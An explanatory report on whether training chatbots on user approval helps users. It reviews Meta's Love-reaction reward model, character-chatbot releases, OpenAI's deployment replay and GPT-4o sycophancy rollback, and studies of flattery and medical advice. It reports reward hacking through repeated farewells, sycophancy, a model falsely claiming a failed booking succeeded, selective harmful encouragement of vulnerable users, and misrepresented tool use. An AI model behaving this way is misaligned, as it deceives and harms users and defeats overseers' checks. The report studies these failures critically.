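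Conversation length is easy to record but hard to interpret. *Leveraging Interesting Facts to Enhance User Engagement with Conversational Interfaces* (2024) tested a new feature in a commercial voice assistant. Conversations became 37% longer and satisfaction ratings rose by 40%, so the extra length was probably welcome. But according to the paper, a longer conversation can also mean that a task took more time, and a shorter one can mean that the user gave up.

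### How many responses a rare reaction needs

Suppose users leave a Love reaction on 0.1% of responses, and a new model raises that to 0.11%, a relative gain (or lift) of 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from rate *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>2</sub> at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \; \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

responses. For this example, that is 7.84 × 0.0021 / 0.0001<sup>2</sup>, or roughly 1.6 million. The table compares a rare reaction with a common one.

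| True lift | Responses per arm, 0.1% reaction rate | Responses per arm, 10% reaction rate |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 228,000 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 1.6 million | 15,000 |
| 5% | 6.4 million | 58,000 |
| 1% | 157 million | 1.4 million |

The formula assumes that responses are independent, but some people react to almost everything and others never do. If each user contributes ten responses and the correlation between reactions from the same user is 0.05, the test needs 45% more responses than the formula gives. Only a company with a very large audience can detect small changes in a rare reaction.

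### Training on Love reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes how Meta trained a reward model on user reactions, used it in multi-objective training, and ran a live test. Meta's researchers chose the Love reaction partly because it correlated with retention. Among new Meta AI users, a Love rate 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The equivalent figures were 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. These results are observational. Enthusiastic users may both react more and return more, so earning more Love reactions wouldn't necessarily bring users back.

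The reward model, P[Love], started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The team trained it to predict whether a user had left a Love reaction, using a million responses, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation. They raised the share of loved responses in this data from about 0.1% to 10% to give the model enough positive examples. On 5,000 later conversations, P[Love] scored a loved response above an unloved one about 85% of the time.

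The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual responses. It also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely respond well to refusals. Filtering out such examples with a safety classifier hardly helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

Before training a policy on P[Love], the researchers tested it against past results. For each of ten earlier models, they averaged P[Love]'s scores on the model's responses to the same 10,000 user prompts and compared that average with the change in Love reactions in the model's A/B test. The correlation was 0.95. With ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, so the relationship is strong even at the low end. The published plot has no numbers on its axes, so readers can't check whether P[Love] predicted the size of the changes correctly. The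 researchers also hadn't trained any of the ten models to earn Love reactions, and a reward model often becomes less accurate once a policy trains against it.

### How the results changed with the weight

The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used a weight of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. The weight for Love was 0 in the first version, 0.1 in the second (about 9% of the total weight) and 0.3 in the third (about 23%). Each reward model scored responses to its own set of prompts, so the weights controlled how much each set counted in training. In the live test, users got one of the three versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

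The table shows the offline scores next to the live result. The safety column shows the share of responses to hostile prompts that broke the safety rules.

| Weight on Love | P[Love] score | Live Love reactions | Offline and live gains | Helpfulness score | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0221 | *baseline* | | 1.53 | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.0260 (+18%) | +9.7% | Same sign, live gain about half as large | 1.46 | 12.8% |
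| 0.3 | 0.0293 (+33%) | +28% | Same sign, similar size | 1.28 | 12.7% |

The sizes can be compared only roughly, because training used extra positive examples, so a P[Love] score isn't a live reaction rate. The live figures are also uncertain. At a rate of 0.1%, a million prompts would produce about 1,000 Love reactions in the baseline arm, compared with 1,097 and 1,280 in the other two. The 95% intervals are 0.7% to 18.7% for the smaller lift and 18.7% to 37.4% for the larger.

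Those intervals treat every prompt as independent, although the team randomized users rather than prompts. With the correlation from the earlier example, the smaller lift would no longer be statistically significant (its p-value would rise from 0.034 to about 0.08), but the larger one would still be clearly significant.

The gain in Love reactions came with losses on the other objectives. The paper reports that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16% at the two weights, but percentages of a Bradley–Terry score mean little because its zero point is arbitrary. If gaps in the score keep their usual meaning, the fall of 0.25 at the higher weight implies that people would prefer the baseline's response in about 56% of comparisons. Safety violations rose by about the same amount at both weights, and needless refusals changed little. These losses were all measured in offline tests. The published live results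 cover only Love reactions, so they don't show whether users noticed the drop in helpfulness.

### How the model earned the reactions

After training on Love reactions, the model sounded more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Response length changed by no more than 2%. Among the ten most common uses, Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The model also learned to say "bye" more often. The word appeared in 0.72% of responses in the baseline, 2.0% at the lower weight and 2.8% at the higher. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to receive one. At the higher weight, the model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn even though the user was continuing the conversation. The team calls this reward hacking, meaning that the model raises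 its reward by using a surface feature instead of by giving a better response.

Most of the 28% lift must have come from something other than the word "bye", such as the warmer tone. If messages with "bye" stayed twice as likely to receive a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the reaction rate.

A broader tendency to end conversations could have contributed more. Both versions trained on Love asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The test measured reactions per prompt, and a model can raise that rate by shortening conversations. One heart in a conversation of ten responses gives a rate of 10%. If the model ends the conversation after eight responses, the same heart gives a rate of 12.5%. The paper doesn't report how many prompts each user sent, so this effect remains possible. Counting Love reactions per user would avoid the problem.

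The researchers suggest fixing this with a constraint that rewards the policy for Love only when its helpfulness score is high. They expect a helpfulness model to penalize a farewell in every turn but not one at the end of a conversation.

### Eight releases of a character chatbot

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), from another Meta team, describes fifteen versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Training relied mainly on one reward model, fitted to annotators' choices of the more engaging response. The results therefore apply to multi-objective training only by analogy, but they provide a rare series of paired offline and live measurements.

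Versions 8 to 15 came out after the public launch in July 2024. For each, the team ran a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic in each arm, and measured two kinds of engagement. Breadth is the share of periods in which a user was active, averaged over all users. Depth is the average amount of activity among users who were active at all. The team also measured the reward model's win rate offline for the new version against the old one, separately for prompts from the public and from internal testers.

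An asterisk marks a lift whose 95% interval includes zero. The last column compares the live results with the win rate on public prompts.

| Version | Win rate, public prompts | Win rate, internal prompts | Breadth | Depth | Agreement in sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4%* | +3.5%* | Unclear |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4%* | Yes, on breadth |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% | Yes |
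| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% | Yes |
| 12 | **70.7%** | 43.7% | +0.1%* | **−2.9%** | No, on depth |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% | Yes |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% | Yes |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4%* | +5.0% | Yes, on depth |

The win rate predicted fairly well whether a release would help, but it was a poor predictor of the size of the gain. Across the eight versions, its correlation was 0.50 with the breadth lift and 0.11 with the depth lift. Version 13 had the largest gain in depth but only the fifth-highest win rate. Excluding version 12, which was overoptimized, raises the correlations to 0.85 and 0.55, so that one model accounts for much of their weakness.

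Version 12 had the highest win rate on public prompts and the worst live result. On internal prompts, the reward model rated the previous version higher, and Nie and colleagues now treat a wide gap between the two win rates as a warning. They also advise keeping win rates below 65% and say that versions 13 to 15 did so, but their table lists version 14 at 68.1%, and it was among the most successful releases. The gap therefore looks like a better warning sign than a fixed ceiling, although only one failure supports using it.

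According to the report's introduction, seven of the eight versions raised both breadth and depth. The report's table shows that seven versions raised breadth and seven raised depth, but only six raised both. In four of those six, both gains are statistically significant.

The depth measure also weakens the causal claim because it compares only active users. Suppose 50 users in each arm send ten messages each, and the new model leads ten others in its arm to send two each. The average per active user in that arm falls from 10 to 8.7, although nobody has used the product less. Reporting breadth alongside depth helps readers notice such cases.

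Some of the gains came from images rather than better text. Version 9 let users ask for pictures, and in an A/B test against text-only versions, that feature raised breadth by 1.7%, as much as the release gained in total. Two other tests each isolated a training choice. Training on prompts from the latest model's conversations gave 10.6% more depth than training on prompts from older models' conversations, and one reinforcement-learning loss gave 1.5% more breadth than another.

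The team also tried reward models for users' own signals, such as giving a thumbs-up or continuing the conversation. These had problems like those of P[Love]. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. Nie and colleagues link this to the flattery in ChatGPT that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o. Users also tended to skip the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the reward model scored long answers above clarifying questions. The team used these signals only to help choose example responses for the model to imitate, and did not train on them directly.

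### Longer conversations and more return visits

Two live measures can also give conflicting results. Irvine and colleagues' study on Chai is old for this field and didn't use reinforcement learning. A 6-billion-parameter chatbot wrote four replies to each message, and a small reward model picked one. The team trained three reward models, which predicted whether the user would continue, whether the user would accept the reply without asking for another, and whether both would happen. The team tested each one on a separate group of new users for 30 days, and tested the chatbot without a reward model on another group as a baseline. The table shows changes relative to that baseline.

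| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for another reply | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | **+23.6%** | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | **+30.3%** |

Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. Selecting for longer conversations produced the longest conversations but the smallest retention gain of the three methods. A company that chose by conversation length after a few days would have picked this method. Selecting for accepted replies barely lengthened conversations but brought back twice as many extra users as selecting for longer conversations.

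The abstract reports a 30% gain in retention alongside conversations up to 70% longer, but in the 30-day test the model with that retention gain lengthened conversations by 16.8%. Irvine and colleagues compare live measures only with each other and publish no offline score. Their paper still has the letter X in place of several numbers, so its details need some caution. But the 30-day test did show that the retention gain kept growing over the month, which Meta's seven-day tests could not have detected.

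### Who publishes the results

Companies ran all three trials on their own products. They decide which tests to publish and which measures to use, and they profit when people use the products more. Outsiders can't repeat the tests because they have no access to the users. Nie and colleagues report engagement only as relative changes, such as a 19.4% rise in depth, so readers can't tell how many messages or minutes that represents.

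Publishing only successful tests would exaggerate the gains, even if every test were run honestly. Suppose a new model truly raises Love reactions by 5%, and the company tests it on a million prompts per arm. The result would be statistically significant about one time in five. If companies published only those results, the reported lifts would average about 11%, more than twice the true figure. This bias is a greater concern for the 9.7% lift, which is just above the significance threshold, than for the 28% lift, which is well above it.

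The published record includes some failures. Nie and colleagues describe version 12 in detail, and Meta's other team gives examples of its model's repeated farewells. A company could provide stronger evidence by announcing a test and its main measure in advance, then publishing the result whatever it is.

### Replaying real conversations before release

A developer can learn something about how a new model would behave in a live product without exposing users to it. In replay, the developer takes recent conversations with the current model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next response. Automatic graders then check the responses. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls this deployment simulation and says the company has already used it to inform release decisions.

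Replayed traffic contains real prompts in their usual proportions, unlike a set of deliberately difficult questions. The new model is also less likely to recognize that it is being tested and change its behavior. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real traffic and 5.1% of replayed traffic as tests, but at least 98.9% of the material in six traditional kinds of evaluation.

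In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared forecasts of model misbehaviour with measurements taken after release. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about using a tool. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the live measurements, though these forecasts included a change made to the method after release.

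When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual sets of difficult prompts. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7.

Overall, however, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Replay was closer than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 where the rate changed substantially. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the live rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay set-up and the real product, which better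 engineering could reduce.

Rare failures are harder to measure. OpenAI doesn't expect its current method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would appear in only about one in ten replays of a million conversations.

Replay also can't capture users' reactions, because they never see the new response. It can measure needless refusals or unsafe answers, but not return visits. Meta took a similar approach when it tested P[Love] on ten earlier models, using a reward model to predict the missing reactions. Such predictions need to be checked against live tests, and Meta's researchers did this.

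A developer using a multi-objective method could replay the same conversations at several weightings and live-test only the most promising weightings. At the rates Meta measured, 10,000 replayed conversations would have contained about 70 responses with "bye" from the baseline and up to 280 from the version with the highest Love weight, a large enough difference to notice before launch. Replay would not have shown the repeated farewells, because it regenerates only one response per conversation.

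Outside researchers lack recent private conversations, so OpenAI also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. For a given misbehaviour, replay on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

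## When user approval and user benefit come apart

A live trial can show that a new model changed what users did, but not whether the change helped them. A "gain for users" can mean that people approve of the responses, that they use the product more, or that they are better off by a measure independent of both. Ratings and votes record approval, while messages and return visits record usage. Benefit might be a correct tax return or a suggested flight that exists. Developers have far less data on benefit because it usually comes after the user has closed the app.

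### An experiment in which all three agree

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as choosing investments or dividing money with someone else. Participants first said which way they were leaning. By random assignment, they then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to a version instructed to be more sycophantic.

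Even the ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Yet on average the chatbot moved people away from their leanings, and on decisions with a correct answer it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations compared with deciding alone. Participants also found it more useful and enjoyable than the more sycophantic version and were somewhat more willing to use it again. The reuse result is the weakest of these (p < 0.10) and concerns one later decision in the experiment, not continued use of a product.

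The result contradicted the predictions of 82% of the 249 researchers surveyed, who had expected the chatbot to push people further towards their initial leanings. Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information in its replies outweighed the flattery. For decisions that depend on personal preference, however, they had no correct answer to check against. Participants became more confident in their choices, but this is better evidence of approval than of benefit.

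### When people prefer the flattering reply

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found a different pattern in two experiments on personal conflicts. In the first, 804 people read about a dispute from a Reddit post whose top comment had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They imagined themselves as the poster and read an AI reply that either took their side or didn't. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which had instructions to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

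The table shows how average ratings after a supportive reply or conversation differed from those after an unsupportive one.

| Measure | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the responses | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −28% | −10% |

Approval and intended usage rose, while willingness to repair the relationship fell. It is less certain whether this left people worse off, because nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, and the study measured intentions rather than later behavior. The comparison chatbot was also told to find fault with the user, so its harshness may explain some of the difference.

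Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks and compared users of a sycophantic chatbot with users of a neutral one. Participants with a chatbot had up to 12 conversations with it about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it and better after each conversation than users of the neutral one, but were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

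They spent no less time with other people, and their emotional well-being was no different. The team had also chosen topics on which uncritical support could be harmful. The evidence of harm is therefore modest. The evidence that approval overstated the benefit is stronger, because the pleasant conversations didn't make people feel better understood by others or more open to being wrong.

In a separate study by the same team, 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. People who picked it were more likely than the other participants to say their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

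Conlon and Schwardmann's participants disliked extra flattery, which seems to contradict these results. The researchers suggest that existing chatbots may already be about as agreeable as users want. Approval would then rise with agreeableness up to that point and fall beyond it. This pattern would fit the results of all three papers, since Cheng's and Ibrahim's teams compared flattery with replies less agreeable than a chatbot's usual ones. The tasks may matter too, because people have more reason to want support in a quarrel than when choosing investments.

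A chatbot can also make people more confident in a wrong belief. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) had people try to work out a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. A popular chatbot's default replies raised their confidence but brought them no closer to the truth. If the rule is "any three rising numbers" and someone suspects "even numbers rising by two", the example 4, 6, 8 fits both, so a chatbot that offers only such examples will strengthen the wrong belief.

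### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had the same problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was too sycophantic. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), says the update combined several changes, intended among other things to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in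 check.

The offline tests generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for it either. The company released the model despite the testers' doubts because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

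The A/B test couldn't show whether the new model benefited users, because OpenAI tracked ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, none of which measures benefit.

OpenAI then changed its release process. It said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also committed to blocking a launch over behaviour or personality problems, even when A/B test results look good. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret a response, but long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval.

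The diagnosis comes from OpenAI's own "early assessment". The company published no reward weights and no experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. OpenAI also published no measurement of harm to users, though it said the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

### How a new reward weakens an old one

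The case matters for multi-objective training because new rewards can outweigh an existing one that nobody has changed. Suppose the primary reward model scores a flattering response 1 point below a candid one, and two new reward models each score it 1 point above. The table shows how flattery changes the weighted sum if each new model gets 30% of the total weight.

| Rewards in use | Effect of flattery on the weighted sum |
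|---|---|
| Primary only | −1.0 |
| Primary and one new reward | 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1 = −0.4 |
| Primary and both new rewards | 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1 = **+0.2** |

If a developer tested each new reward separately, flattery would still lower the total both times, but it raises the total when both rewards are used together. Keeping the primary weight at 1 and giving each new reward a weight of 0.75 has the same result, because the ratio between the weights determines which response scores higher.

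The example simplifies what happened at OpenAI, where some changes, such as memory and fresher data, weren't reward signals. Meta's researchers had a score for helpfulness, so they noticed that it fell when they added a reward for Love reactions. A developer may have no test for a quality that the old reward maintained, and can then miss its decline. The final combination therefore needs its own tests, even if every addition has passed separately.

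### Training on simulated approval

OpenAI withdrew its update within days, so the case can't show what longer training on approval would do. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explored this with simulated users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with safety training. In each round, the chat model talked to simulated users, a language model supplied the users' approval or disapproval, and the researchers trained the chat model to produce more of the responses that earned approval.

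In one setting, a user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the error. The simulated users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, modelled on therapy, users described a temptation such as drug use and approved when the model encouraged it. The original model almost always responded safely, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging users to give in.

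The team then made most of the therapy users give sensible feedback. Only 2% still rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background information suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the background information didn't include gullibility.

Average scores easily miss harm like this. If a model harmed half of those 2% and nobody else, a test on typical users would find harm in 1% of conversations. When 2% of the users in training were of this kind, standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the therapy model before and after training.

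Williams and colleagues mixed in safety comparisons from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, up to 75% of the training data. The models did better on safety tests, but their harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell little. Mixing in safety data resembles adding a harmlessness objective, although the team combined datasets instead of summing rewards. Perhaps the safety data and the user feedback rarely conflicted on the same prompt, so the model could refuse the dangerous requests in the safety data and still encourage vulnerable users elsewhere.

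Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, the trained model stopped lying and began talking users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

No real people took part, and the researchers chose situations in which harm would earn approval. They describe one of their four settings, in which users are unsure whether to try something harmful, as unrealistic. In a real product, such conversations would be a small part of the traffic, which might make the behaviour harder to learn but would also make it harder to find.

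### Good medical scores, poor results for patients

A trial led by Andrew Bean at the University of Oxford measured benefit by checking real people's answers against those doctors had agreed on in advance. It tested benchmarks in general rather than multi-objective training, so it is relevant to the assumption that test prompts and judges can stand in for users.

The trial gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios to work through. They had to name a likely condition and choose a next step, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. In a further test, another language model played the patient, with instructions to use lay language and no medical knowledge. VentureBeat's *Just add humans* reports these results:

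| Who worked through the scenario | Relevant condition identified |
|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% |
| Simulated users with a model | 60.7% |
| People without one of the models | 47.0% |
| People with a model | at most 34.5% |

People who used a model were worse at naming a condition than people who didn't. They chose the right next step at most 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group. The models alone averaged 56.3%.

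Given the full scenario, GPT-4o named a relevant condition 94.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*. In conversation with people, it did so 65.7% of the time, and at most 34.5% of people's final answers included one. The rate therefore fell by about 29 percentage points in conversation, and by at least another 31 between the conversation and the final answer.

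Users often left out important details. One described severe stomach pain without saying where it was, and Command R+ suggested indigestion instead of gallstones. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, describes two people with symptoms of the same type of brain haemorrhage. The model recommended going to hospital to the one who wrote of the "worst headache ever", but recommended lying down in a dark room to the one who called the headache "terrible". When a model mentioned the right condition, users still had to pick it out from an average of 2.2 suggestions.

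The simulated users did nearly twice as well as the real ones. In *AI in primary care*, Payne, Bean and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither medical exams nor conversations between models reliably predict how well models do with real people. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) compares the testing these researchers want to clinical trials of new medicines.

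The participants followed scripts, and people who are actually ill may describe their symptoms differently. The models tested are also old. CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a reprinted New York Times article, includes OpenAI's reply that its newer models answer health questions much better and ask follow-up questions about six times as often. More follow-up questions could reduce the loss from incomplete descriptions, but OpenAI based its reply on internal data rather than a repeat of the trial.

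Training a model on user approval could make it less likely to ask such questions, as Meta's experience with thumbs-up and Love reactions suggests. A question may earn the model no reward even when the patient needs it.

### The case for trusting approval

Approval is still often the best evidence a developer has of what benefits users. Users know why they asked, what they have already tried and how much detail they want, and no expert panel could match that knowledge across millions of conversations. Extra flattery didn't fool Conlon and Schwardmann's participants. A developer that overrules users relies on its own judgement of what is good for them, which may be wrong or serve the company's interests.

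Some people value the support that others call sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), which analyses users' posts about ChatGPT, reports that many found it an accessible source of therapeutic help. Removing that support could hurt them, even if it protects others. OpenAI acknowledged in its first account that one default personality can't suit everyone, and promised users more control. But given a choice of styles, people may choose flattery, as most participants did in Ibrahim and colleagues' test.

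The argument for deferring to users is strongest on matters of taste and values. Researchers who count an apology as a good outcome, for example, are judging someone else's friendship. The argument is much weaker when the user approves because of a mistake. If a user gives a thumbs-up after a model falsely claims to have booked a flight, the user still wanted the flight, so a developer who trains the model to admit the error is serving the user's own aim.

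A stated intention to help the user does not prevent harmful advice, either. When Williams and colleagues had their trained models write out their reasoning, the text almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

### Outcomes that avoid both problems

Developers can check whether a model helped users reach goals they chose themselves, rather than rely on users' approval or on the developers' own idea of a good life. They can check some results directly, such as whether a booking exists, code runs or a calculation is right, and use independent experts to judge others. In the medical trial, participants were trying to find the right care, and doctors unconnected with the chatbots' developers had decided the correct answers.

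Advice about a career or a relationship can't be checked against a correct answer, so developers can ask people at the start what they hope to achieve, then ask weeks later how it went. The later answer is still an opinion, but by then the person knows the consequences. Developers can also ask about the user's life instead of the chatbot, as Ibrahim and colleagues did with social satisfaction. Both approaches need random assignment and lose participants over time. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, about 16% of the people with a chatbot didn't complete all 12 conversations.

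A developer could compare two weightings of the same objectives by randomly assigning volunteers to one or the other and recording both their immediate ratings and their later results. If one weighting earned better ratings on medical questions but led fewer people to the right care, the developer would know not to use those ratings as a reward for medical advice.
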